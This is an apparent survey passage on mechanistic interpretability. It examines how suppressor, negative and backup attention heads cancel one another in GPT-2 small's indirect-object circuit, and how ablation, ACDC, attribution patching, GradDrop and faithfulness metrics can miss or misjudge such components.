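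Changing the corrupted prompt partly tests this explanation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also used prompts in which the two names trade places, so that both appear in both versions. The interaction effects almost disappeared, and the rank correlation between the heads' noising and denoising effects rose from 0.51 to 0.92, although the model was the same. Head 10.7 could presumably find "Mary" in both runs, so both experiments would include its suppression and understate the name movers' effects.

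Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. The interaction is zero whenever the computation downstream of the head is affine over the values involved. Otherwise, its size is bounded by how much the head's output differs between the prompts, how much the rest of the stream differs, and how curved the downstream computation is. Affine suppression can therefore cancel a head completely and contribute nothing to the interaction.

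Much of the interaction in the IOI circuit has the wrong sign to come from suppression of the heads concerned. Suppressing a head's output in the clean run makes its noising effect smaller than its denoising effect, but heads 8.6 and 5.5 show the reverse. Restoring either one alone to the corrupted run does nothing, while removing it from the clean run does a lot of damage, because each depends on other heads in the same chain. The sizes of the interaction effects for all 26 heads in the circuit add up to about 12.4. Only 5.1 of that is negative, the sign suppression would produce, and the three name movers account for 4.3 of the 5.1.

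That negative part combines the effects of suppressors weakening and backups compensating, plus some from rescaling and the MLPs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues don't separate these, but they report how each backup head's noising effect changes when the three name movers are removed. The changes sum to +1.06 over the eight backup heads, compared with +1.52 for 10.7 alone. Head 11.2 accounts for 0.60 of the backups' total, going from −0.36 to +0.24. It therefore behaves like 10.7, hurting the right answer in the intact model but not once the name movers are removed. Suppression makes up about 80% of the change across these nine heads if 11.2 is counted as a suppressor, and about 60% if it is counted as a backup, as Wang and colleagues did. Neither figure includes 11.10 or any interaction among the nine.

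McDougall and colleagues got a lower number. They ablated the name movers, recorded how much each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference changed, and divided each change by the total. The two negative heads accounted for 39%. This is compatible with the estimate of 60% or more because their method counts changes in what each head writes directly to the output, while the other counts changes in the effect of corrupting the head, including every later response. The share of self-repair that comes from suppression therefore depends on the method, even on one task in one small model.

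Redundancy can hide components without any suppressor. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied the early MLPs in GPT-2 small's method of completing a span of years with a later year. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. The two MLPs overlap in function, so ablating either one lowers the score more when the other is already ablated.

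### A line or a switch

The remaining 61% in McDougall and colleagues' count came from heads that seem to work differently from the negative ones. Backup heads do the opposite of copy suppression. They attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and they raise its score. When the name movers are ablated, backup heads attend more to the name and negative heads attend less, and both changes help the logit difference recover.

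On this account, backup heads change what they do when another component is ablated. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no such change is needed. In their view, each component that appears to compensate has a fixed link to the ablated component. The link is active in the intact model, and ablation only reveals it.

A single ablation can't distinguish a component that switches on only when the signal falls below some level from one that responds a little to every small change. It compares only two points, the signal present and the signal gone, and both components can give the same responses there. They differ at intermediate levels. As the signal weakens, the first component's response stays flat and then rises, while the second's changes in a straight line.

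To see what happens in between, Ahmad and colleagues treated the signal as a dose. They took pairs of prompts with opposite answers and recorded the activation of an important component on each. Call the midpoint of the two activations m, and the second minus the first Δ. They then set the component to

m − (λ/2) × Δ

At λ = 1 it has its normal value, at λ = 0 it carries no information about which answer is right, and at λ = −1 it has the value belonging to the opposite answer. At each dose they measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer, by giving it the value it would take on the partner prompt and recording how much of the model's preference disappeared. They fitted

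contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the dose and γ is the slope. When γ is negative, the later component helps the right answer more as the signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight. When γ is positive it passes the signal along, and they call it a relay.

An ordinary ablation therefore sets λ to a value that nobody chose. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so m = 2 and Δ = −2. Setting it to zero corresponds to λ = −2, which is past the opposite answer's value at λ = −1. For a neuron with activations of 1 and −1, zero corresponds to λ = 0. So the λ for zero ablation varies by component and prompt, which could account for some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda reported.

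Ahmad and colleagues ran the test on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which were asked to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers had already used the weights alone to identify later neurons and similar units whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81 that the important neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

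A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B acts as a counterweight. Averaged over true and false statements, its fitted line is roughly −0.22 − 0.73λ. It pushes against the correct verdict by 0.95 in the normal model (λ = 1) and by 0.22 when the signal is neutralized (λ = 0), and it supports the correct verdict by 0.51 when the signal is reversed (λ = −1). A researcher who measured the neuron only after an ablation could conclude that the ablation had recruited it, when it had only reduced its opposition to the correct verdict.

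They fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at the two half doses, where the typical error was 9% of each component's range. This shows that the responses are smooth and nearly straight between the fitted doses, which is evidence against a sudden switch. The test doesn't favor a line over other smooth curves. A slightly curved fit predicted the half doses better, and the responses level off past λ = −1.

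The weights, which ablation does not alter, also provide evidence. The more closely a later component's input weights lined up with what the important neuron writes, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes checked. That is far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, perhaps because moving a component towards another natural value shrinks the residual stream less than removing the component does.

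### The supposed backups, head by head

Ahmad and colleagues ran the same test on the IOI circuit, using pairs of sentences with the two names swapped and dosing heads 9.6 and 9.9 together. Ten heads from their list are in layers 10 and 11, where the dosed heads can influence them. Seven of the ten responded linearly to the dose, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, which was seven times as steep as the next.

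Head 11.10 was the exception. Its response fell and then rose, because it depends on the name movers largely through 10.7, which was changing at the same time. With 10.7 included among the dosed heads, 11.10 also fit the pattern, and its slope went from −0.07 to −0.27. The other two, 10.1 and 10.6, barely responded.

These slopes are fairly consistent with the changes that Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured for 10.7 and the eight backups. The removal covers all three name movers, while the dose covers only the two in layer 9.

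| Head | Noising effect, intact model | Noising effect, name movers ablated | Slope in the dose study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 (negative head) | −1.25 | +0.27 | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | +0.05 | +0.31 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | +0.18 | +0.27 | −0.012 (not reliable) |
| 11.9 | +0.05 | +0.11 | −0.018 |
| 9.7 | +0.34 | +0.36 | out of reach |
| 10.1 | +0.11 | +0.13 | −0.004 (not reliable) |
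| 9.0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | out of reach |
| 10.10 | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.018 |

The same three heads change most in both studies, in the same order. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, which Wang and colleagues described as resembling name movers, are among those that change least. Vaidvanathan and colleagues expected the noising effects of these heads to grow once the name movers were removed, but found that they changed by less than 0.02.

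This was nearly bound to happen for 9.0, which can't compensate for the name movers because it can't read their outputs. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer, and 10.0 is in a later one. The results for 10.10 and 10.1 are more informative because both could have responded to 9.6 and 9.9. They look like weak name movers that copy the right name even without ablation, but that a search finds only after the strong ones are ablated. Rushing and Nanda's observation that backup heads move names on ordinary text, with nothing ablated, is consistent with this.

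Head 10.2, which goes from almost nothing to +0.31, is the best candidate for a dormant backup. Wang and colleagues noted that it attends equally to both names and copies both. In the intact model, its contributions to "Mary" and "John" would then largely cancel in the logit difference, so the head would look inactive even though it was copying both names. If losing the name movers shifts its attention towards "Mary", as McDougall and colleagues' account of backup heads predicts, the contributions no longer cancel and the head appears to become active. Its response in the dose study was linear, so it needn't have a threshold at which it turns on.

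This doesn't establish that all seven heads on a line were opposing the answer beforehand, because a negative slope means only that a head helps more as the signal weakens. The name mover 10.0 has a slope of −0.054, yet it supports the right answer in the intact model. Heads 10.7 and 11.2 are counterweights in the ordinary sense of the word, but 10.0 and 10.10 are helpers that would help a little more if the others did less.

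There may also be a kind of recruitment that the dose study couldn't detect. Exchanging the names changes which name the heads copy but, even at λ = 0, preserves whatever their outputs have in common on the two prompts, including any signal that a name has been copied. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the part of the name movers' output that points towards "Mary" made little difference to how most backup heads responded, so those heads must be reading something else. If they read a general signal that the task has been done, the dose didn't change it. Rushing and Nanda's guess about why backups exist involves this sort of signal. They suggest that a head that performs a task may also erase the cue that the task needs doing, so that ablating the head leaves the cue for a later head to act on.

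Ten heads is also a small sample, and the count of seven depends on how the experiment measures a head's contribution. With the reference values Ahmad and colleagues used for the larger models, all ten heads had reliable slopes, though the predictions at the half doses fit less closely. A cleaner test of recruitment would reduce the name movers' whole output in steps, towards an output that carries no name, and measure the contributions of heads 10.2 and 10.6. The contribution of a backup that becomes active only when the name movers fail would stay flat over the early steps and then rise.

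## Where do automated circuit-discovery methods lose cancelling components?

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its components when each head's inputs count separately. That is too many to test by hand, so researchers use algorithms that score the connections and discard those with low scores. These algorithms can lose cancelling components at several steps. Some losses are estimation errors, which a better approximation would fix. In other cases the algorithm estimates its target quantity correctly, but cancellation makes that quantity small.

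### Greedy pruning

ACDC prunes the full network, G, to a smaller one, H, working backwards from the output. At each component it tests the incoming connections in turn, generally those from the latest layers first, and removes connection e for good if

KL(G, H without e) − KL(G, H) < τ

where KL is the divergence between the two networks' predictions, averaged over the prompts, and τ is the pruning threshold. Every later test runs on the network as pruned so far.

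In the earlier example, head A adds 2.0 to the score, head B responds to A by adding −1.8, and the other components add 1.5. Suppose also that A writes nothing without a signal from an earlier head, X, and that the model is choosing between only two words, so the score determines their probabilities. Replacing each connection separately in the full model gives:

| Connection replaced | Score | Change in score | KL divergence |
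|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | | 0 |
| B to output | 3.5 | +1.8 | 0.14 |
| A to output | −0.3 | −2.0 | 0.38 |
| A to B | 3.5 | +1.8 | 0.14 |
| X to A | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.003 |

Testing connections instead of whole heads separates A's two routes, so at a threshold of 0.01 ACDC keeps the first three connections. But it removes the connection one step further back, from X, because that connection feeds both of A's routes, and replacing it changes the score only by A's total effect, which is below the threshold. ACDC then removes everything that acts only through X. The resulting circuit contains A and B but not the signal that drives them, and it scores 1.5.

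KL divergence makes these methods more likely to lose cancelling components because, for small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change in score. Replacing the connection from X changes the score a tenth as much as replacing the one from A to the output, but the divergence is less than a hundredth as large.

The order of removal also matters. Suppose ten connections from components later than B each add 0.1 to the score, and the threshold is 0.02. ACDC removes all ten, because each removal increases the divergence by less than 0.02, and the score falls to 0.7. Removing B then raises the score to 2.5, which is closer to the full model's prediction, so the divergence falls from 0.08 to 0.03. ACDC therefore removes B, although it would have kept B if it had tested B first. With B gone, nothing offsets A, and the connection from X survives.

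### What the search optimizes

A search can use measures other than KL divergence. The original work on the sentences about Mary and John used the logit difference, and ACDC can search for a circuit that keeps this difference high. The search then follows the signed rule from the earlier example, so it removes B at every threshold.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that its search of GPT-2 small found none of the negative heads when the target was logit difference. With KL divergence as the target, the search recovered them only at very small thresholds. The paper's explanation is that each method optimizes a single metric, so it systematically misses components that harm performance on that metric.

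That explanation fits the logit difference better than KL divergence, which counts both a rise and a fall in the score as departures from the full model. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of small changes, which may explain why keeping the negative heads still required such small thresholds. Earlier pruning may also have left the circuit less confident than the full model, so that removing a suppressor brought the two closer together.

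The choice of metric also affects how well ACDC recovers the rest of the circuit. The researchers compared the circuits ACDC found with circuits that people had found by hand, using a score where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is chance. On the sentences about Mary and John, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference. On a task about completing a span of years, it scored 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46 with that task's own metric. On a third task, completing the documentation of Python functions, the choice of metric made almost no difference. These scores depend on the accuracy of the hand-found circuits, which the researchers expect to include some unnecessary connections and lack some important ones.

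They also tried two rules that seem better suited to suppressors. One removes a connection if that doesn't move the logit difference further from the full model's. This was unstable, because the same connection could be kept when the circuit's logit difference was below the model's and removed when it was above. In one run of an early version, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. The other rule removes a connection only if that changes the logit difference little in either direction. It would keep B in the example, but on the sentences about Mary and John it agreed with the hand-made circuit even less than the ordinary logit-difference rule did.

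### Replacing the experiment with a gradient

Testing each part of a large model takes too many runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The exact effect of a connection e on a metric L is

exact effect = L(clean run with e set to its corrupted value) − L(clean run)

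Attribution patching estimates it with a gradient:

estimated effect = (corrupted value − clean value) · (gradient of L with respect to e, in the clean run)

The estimate assumes that the metric's gradient at the clean value stays constant all the way to the corrupted value. Two forward passes and one backward pass produce the estimates for every connection.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this into a search method called edge attribution patching. It ranks connections by the absolute value of their estimated effects and keeps the top k. It removes no connections during scoring, so the order of testing can't matter. Using the absolute value also lets suppressors rank high. If the estimates in the example were exact, B's connection to the output would score 1.8 and A's 2.0, so both would rank high. The connection from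 X to A would still score 0.2 and rank last.

Edge attribution patching can't use KL divergence as its metric. In the clean run the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and every connection gets the same score. Syed and colleagues therefore used task metrics such as the logit difference. Their method matched the manually identified circuits more closely than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

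The individual estimates were much less accurate than this success suggests. On the Python task, they explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were about twice as large on average. For one outlying connection, corruption raised the logit difference slightly, but the gradient predicted a much larger rise. The approximation can therefore overstate the effect of a connection that works against the answer, as well as miss such a connection.

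Syed and colleagues recommend running edge attribution patching first and then ACDC on what remains. This did better on the Python task than edge attribution patching alone. But if ACDC uses the logit difference, it will remove the suppressors that the first stage kept by using absolute values.

The integrated-gradients variant, usually called EAP-IG, replaces the single slope in the formula with the average gradient over several points between the corrupted run and the clean one. This makes the estimate less sensitive to curvature in the metric. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, because the divergence isn't at its minimum at the points in between.

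Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, distinguish EAP-IG, which handles all the components together, from integrated gradients applied to one head at a time. For a single head, with enough points, the average slope multiplied by the distance equals the exact change in the metric. If B is free to respond, a perfect version applied to head A would give A's total effect of 0.2. A search that drops everything below 0.5 would therefore still lose A, however accurate the integration.

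### Direct and indirect gradients

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank components by estimated effect, then run exact patching from the top of the list. Exact patching corrects an overestimate in one run, but it may never reach a component whose effect the gradient estimate badly understates.

They found two common reasons for such underestimates. One is that when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, its gradient is nearly zero, even if the corrupted prompt would change the weight a lot. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps.

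The other reason is cancellation. A backward pass returns only the sum of the slopes along every route from a component to the output. Head A's direct route contributes 2.0 and its route through B contributes −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the second route by 10%, giving −1.98, the estimated total is 0.02, which is an error of 90%. If it understates that route by 10%, the estimate is 0.38, so the approximation can also make a cancelled component look more important than it is.

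Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer and sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This has the same effect as freezing the layer. In a model with L layers, the new score is

score = average over prompts of [ 1/(L − 1) × sum over layers of |estimate with that layer dropped| ]

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. The improved screening method, AtP\*, combines GradDrop with the attention fix.

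Suppose A is in layer 9 and B in layer 10 of a 12-layer model, and the ordinary estimate for A is 0.02. Dropping layer 10 removes B's response and gives 2.0. Dropping layer 9 gives zero, and dropping any of the other ten layers leaves the estimate at 0.02. The sum is 2.2, and dividing by 11 gives a score of 0.2, ten times the original estimate. Only the layer-10 term captures the direct effect, so the score falls as the model gets deeper, to 0.08 with 36 layers.

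Kramár and colleagues found evidence in Pythia-12B that automated methods can miss cancelling components. Their clean prompt named the city Barcelona and led to its country, Spain, and the corrupted prompt replaced these with Beijing and China. GradDrop moved the most badly underestimated neurons much higher in the ranking. To check whether cancellation was responsible, they divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect, ignoring signs. The median ratio was 0.77 among components with any direct effect, but two of the recovered neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. If their direct and total effects had the same sign, other routes cancelled 81% and 92% of these neurons' direct effects.

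A third recovered neuron had no direct effect, so its ratio was zero. Two indirect routes might have cancelled, but the ratio wouldn't reflect that. The direct evidence for cancellation is therefore two neurons on one pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues also found that GradDrop helps less when they average over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one pair. They recommend it for studying single pairs.

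GradDrop can correct a bad estimate, but it doesn't change what the exact test measures. Once A reaches the top of the list, exact patching gives its total effect of 0.2. Kramár and colleagues accept that their target gives less weight to components when later layers compensate for their removal. But they question whether a search needs to look for large direct effects, since these take little compute to calculate for every component. Direct effects also miss any component that contributes only by feeding others.

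The AtP* paper leaves GradDrop out of its version for connections, where it would multiply much of the computation by about half the number of layers. The paper argues that the connections leaving a component already reveal its separate routes. This is true of A's connections to B and to the output, but the connection from X still gets a small score. A researcher would have to notice that two strong connections leave A and then trace A's inputs separately.

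### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang improve the estimate in a different way. Let M be the metric, a the component's clean output, and δ the change from the clean output to the corrupted one. Their corrected estimate is

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The first term is ordinary attribution patching. In the second, H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the component's output moves. Computing this term takes one extra backward pass. If δ is large, the method splits it into smaller steps and applies the correction at each.

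Tests of the correction covered models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters and measured error against exact patching. On GPT-2 small, with the sentences about Mary and John, the average error on the five most important heads was 18% of the range of exact effects. One correction reduced it to 12%, and five smaller steps reduced it to 3%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 20% to 8% with one correction and to 4% with five steps. On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, but five steps reduced it to 18%.

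Exact patching ranks head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, which helps detect the repeated name, 7th of 144 heads. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. The correction moves it up to 12th. Most of the error in attribution patching came from how the rest of the network responds to a change. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost unrelated to the curvature of the whole network's response.

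Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. A component whose routes cancel should often trigger the warning, because its first term is small. If A's estimate is 0.02 and the second term adds the missing 0.18, the corrected estimate would be 0.2 and the warning score is 9, far above the suggested cutoff of 0.3. Like GradDrop, the correction fixes the error that cancellation causes in the estimate but leaves the cancellation in the result.

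Their paper also reports a "cancellation ratio" for the second-order terms that their method leaves out. To save computing time, they correct only the components that trigger the warning. The omitted terms can be positive for some components and negative for others, and these partly offset each other when summed. The ratio is the absolute value of their sum divided by the sum of their absolute values. A low ratio means that the leftover errors of *different* components mostly cancel, so the total is more accurate than in the worst case. It doesn't measure whether one component's effects cancel along different paths.

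### Averaging over prompts

Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but they estimate it by averaging the absolute effects. A head that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half has a contribution of zero by the definition but not by the estimate. They measure the difference with a cancellation ratio of their own:

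1 − |sum of effects over prompts| / (sum of |effects| over prompts)

This measure is 1 when the effects cancel completely and 0 when they all have the same sign. They found frequent cancellation in Pythia models of several sizes on sentences like the ones about Mary and John. Head 24.5 in Pythia-6.9B is a clear case from another task, because its effect depends on whether the answer is a place or a language.

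Taking absolute values before averaging keeps these heads in the ranking, but an exact test that follows the written definition would still reject them. Edge attribution patching also averages absolute values. ACDC with KL divergence avoids much of the problem because the divergence on each prompt is never negative. With the logit difference, a rise on one prompt can offset a fall on another.

### Suppressors that never change

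Suppose head D writes the same output on every prompt, and this output lowers the score by 1.8. Mean ablation leaves D's output unchanged, so the score doesn't change. Resample ablation has no effect either, because D's output is the same on the clean and corrupted prompts. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between D's clean and corrupted outputs, which is zero, so D's attribution is zero whatever the gradient is. GradDrop and the curvature correction multiply by the same difference, so they can't recover D either.

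Zero ablation would raise the score by 1.8 and reveal D. Whether D belongs in the circuit depends on the task. A constant output can't favour the right name across many sentences with different names, but it matters more when the possible answers are always the same, such as the labels A and B. A constant push towards B could offset much of what another head writes in favour of A, and the circuit would include that head but not the component that offsets it.

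Such constant contributions were common in Oskin's measurements, but zero ablation does worse on some tasks. On the sentences about Mary and John, ACDC's agreement with the hand-made circuit fell from 0.87 to 0.54 when zeros replaced the corrupted values. Zeros worked better on two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, where ACDC recovered the whole circuit at any threshold.

### Adding denoising to the search

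All of these methods normally use noising. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* combines noising with denoising and sorts connections into three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate's inputs contribute separately. Noising finds all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates, and denoising finds all the inputs to OR and ADDER gates.

Under noising, ACDC drops one of the two inputs to an OR gate, while edge attribution patching drops both. ACDC removes the first input it tests because the other still works, then keeps the second because it has become essential. The order of testing therefore determines which input ACDC keeps. Edge attribution patching scores each input with the other in place, so neither appears to matter.

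The combined version of ACDC adds the increase in KL divergence on the clean run to the increase on the corrupted run, and removes a connection if the sum is below the threshold. Connections are classified by running separate noising and denoising searches that keep equal numbers of connections. Those found only by noising count as AND, those found only by denoising count as OR, and those found by both count as ADDER.

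On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing noising circuits of the same size, and the combined circuits varied less between runs. In isolation, the combined circuits matched the full model about as well as the noising circuits did. The OR gates mostly joined heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned the same role, as expected if those heads back each other up.

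The worked examples in that study have only positive inputs. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same gates and describes each input as 1 or 0, a description that doesn't cover inputs that subtract. The tests can still be applied to opposed components, but the results depend on how the components are connected.

If two heads read the prompt separately and push in opposite directions, both noising and denoising detect each head, as long as the metric counts changes in either direction. The pair counts as an ADDER gate with one negative input. If B always responds in proportion to A, denoising the connection from X gives the same 0.2 as noising it, and adding the two small effects does little to keep the connection in the circuit.

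Denoising does help when B can't respond in the corrupted run, as happens with copy suppression when the corrupted prompt contains different names. The combined search then keeps the connection. But the connection appears only under denoising, so the classification labels it an OR input, which suggests that A has a backup. Name mover 9.9 shows the same pattern. A researcher relying on the gate labels could mistake suppression for redundancy.

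## Can a circuit match the model while leaving out components that cancel?

Circuit faithfulness compares a circuit's score with the full model's. The difference is the combined effect of everything the circuit leaves out, so omitted components with opposite effects can cancel. In the running example, where head A adds 2.0 and head B subtracts 1.8, a circuit that leaves out only B scores 3.5, while the model scores 1.7. A circuit that leaves out both heads scores 1.5, which is much closer to the model's score with fewer components.

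### A simpler circuit with a better score

Something similar happened on the sentences about Mary and John. The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found had a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of it. They also tested a simpler circuit with half as many heads, which had no negative heads, no backup heads, and fewer of the heads that detect the repeated name. Its logit difference differed from the model's by only 0.1.

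The simpler circuit is the larger one with 13 heads removed, so it can't have captured more of the mechanism. Its score is closer to the model's because of which heads are missing. Removing only the two negative heads raises the larger circuit's score to 4.07, above the model's. The other 11 heads together support the right answer, and removing them too lowers the score by about half a point. The result almost exactly matches the model's score only because the two removals happen to have opposite effects of similar size.

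Wang and colleagues knew that a close match could mislead, and gave an example with redundancy instead of suppression. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them to get the answer. A researcher who finds one of the two will see a perfect match and have half the explanation. They therefore added a criterion they called completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when the same parts are missing from both. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the model and C for the circuit. Then for every set K of components in the circuit,

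|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example, let K be the one circuit the researcher found. Removing it leaves C with nothing, while M carries on with the twin.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so they sampled K, the set of components to remove, in three ways: at random, by taking a whole class of heads such as the name movers, and by a greedy search that added one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible. Random sets and whole classes were enough to show that the simpler circuit didn't match the model, because the full model did much better than the circuit after the same removals. When the name movers are removed, for instance, the full model still has backup heads, and its negative heads stop suppressing the answer, while the simpler circuit has neither kind of head.

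The 26-head circuit passed those tests, but the greedy search found sets of heads that opened a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's whole score. It found similarly large gaps for the simpler circuit. Most of these sets mixed heads with different roles, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. Negative head 10.7 appears in three of the four sets they list for the larger circuit, but so do a name mover and two of the heads that help detect the repeated name. So the sets don't show that the circuit's error is in suppression.

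The completeness test can also miss components that cancel, because K can contain only components already in the circuit. Suppose the circuit contains everything except A and B. Whatever a researcher removes from it, A and B stay in the full model and add a net 0.2, so the gap never exceeds 0.2. The test detects missing components only if they respond to something inside the circuit, as the backup and negative heads respond to the name movers.

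### Removing the circuit, and removing everything

The opposite experiment is to ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. If the circuit does the task, the model should then fail at it, and ablating the whole model should do at least as much damage.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues tried this on the same 26 heads, with the 1,000 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts from their head-by-head measurements.

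| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. If the effects of ablating the circuit and ablating the other heads added, the total damage would have been about 6.2. The actual damage differed from this sum by −2.52, which is the interaction effect between the two groups.

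This happens because ablating the circuit pushes the model past neutral. Each pair of sentences ends in the same word, so replacing every head's output makes the model compute exactly what it computes on the corrupted prompt. Neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in that prompt, so the model should have little preference between them. Ablating only the circuit leaves 118 heads still processing the original sentence, and they push the score another 1.08 towards "John". The same heads push it 1.44 towards "Mary" when the circuit is intact, so neither number describes their effect in general.

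Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove that the effect of ablating a group of components equals the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone, plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. The 118 heads outside the circuit have more than 10³⁵ such subsets. A circuit's faithfulness gap is the sum of all these terms, so it can be near zero even if some of them are large.

Shi and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in connections, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They compared published circuits with random ones, built by tracing random paths from the model's input to its output. For the sentences about Mary and John, and for the task of completing a span of years with a later year, removing the whole model had less effect than removing the circuit when they replaced values with those from a corrupted prompt, but not when they replaced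 them with zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

They also removed connections from the circuits themselves, starting with the least important. They could remove about half the connections in the circuit for spans of years, and about a fifth of those in the Mary and John circuit, without changing circuit faithfulness. In the Mary and John circuit, the score didn't change steadily in one direction as they removed more connections, which they attribute to complex mechanisms such as the negative heads.

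These results don't make the circuits arbitrary. The Mary and John circuit matched the full model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model did. Since leaving out a random tenth of the network makes the match substantially worse, a small circuit that matches the model must include many of the right components, or leave out components whose effects cancel unusually well, or both.

### The same circuit, from 87% to over 100%

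Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured a circuit faithfulness gap of 1.44, and Wang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.46 for the same 26 heads. The two studies ablated the rest of the model differently. One used values from a corrupted prompt at every word, while the other used averages and distinguished between positions in the sentence.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six such choices, including whether to ablate heads or connections, which values to put in their place, and at which words. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices. They then retested the Mary and John circuit, expressing its logit difference as a percentage of the model's. The original method gave 87%. The score was lower when they used corrupted values instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every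 word instead of only the positions that the circuit leaves out.

Ablating connections instead of heads gave much higher scores. When the test ablated connections at specific word positions, the version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the connections left out of the circuit were, on balance, suppressing the right answer. A researcher using this version would have learned that the circuit lacked some suppression of the right answer, while one using the original version would have concluded that it lacked some support for it.

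Averaging over prompts can also hide errors that offset each other. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit appears to recover 100% of the model's logit difference, although its value is 25% too low on the first prompt and twice the model's on the second. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues compared the average logit differences. When Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each prompt first, the scores were substantially higher and varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A percentage can become that large when the model's logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues argue that when a circuit's scores vary this much, its average at least partly reflects very high scores offsetting very low ones.

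The choice of ablation can even determine which components count as part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose mechanism is known because its weights were compiled from a program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if its value is replaced with zeros, which destroys the position information, but not if it is replaced with the value from another input, which changes nothing. Three search algorithms that used values from other inputs had appeared to make mistakes on this model because the answer key was based on replacement with zeros. When the researchers changed the key to match the algorithms' ablation, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. They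 conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

### When a search chooses what to leave out

In the cases so far, nobody was trying to make the omitted effects cancel. But an algorithm that rewards small circuits with accurate outputs effectively favors cancellation, because leaving out components that cancel makes the circuit smaller and keeps its output accurate. Suppose 20 components each raise or lower the score by up to 1 point, and their effects add. They have about a million subsets, and typically thousands of these have effects that sum to within 0.01 of zero. A search could leave out any one of these subsets without noticeably changing the score, even if every component in it has a large effect.

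In 2025 and 2026, researchers argued about whether this problem affects a new kind of model, the weight-sparse transformer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They pruned the models to isolate the part responsible for each of several simple tasks. Many of the resulting circuits contained neurons that matched natural concepts, with few connections between them.

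Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main result on small models trained on simple stories, then tested whether the pruned circuits did what the models did. One test used a made-up rule that the model had no reason to learn. After a sentence opening about a girl, such as "when rita went to the woods", the correct next word was "when", and after one about a boy it was "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed this rule more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The model almost certainly had no mechanism for the made-up rule, so pruning must have created one through which parts it removed.

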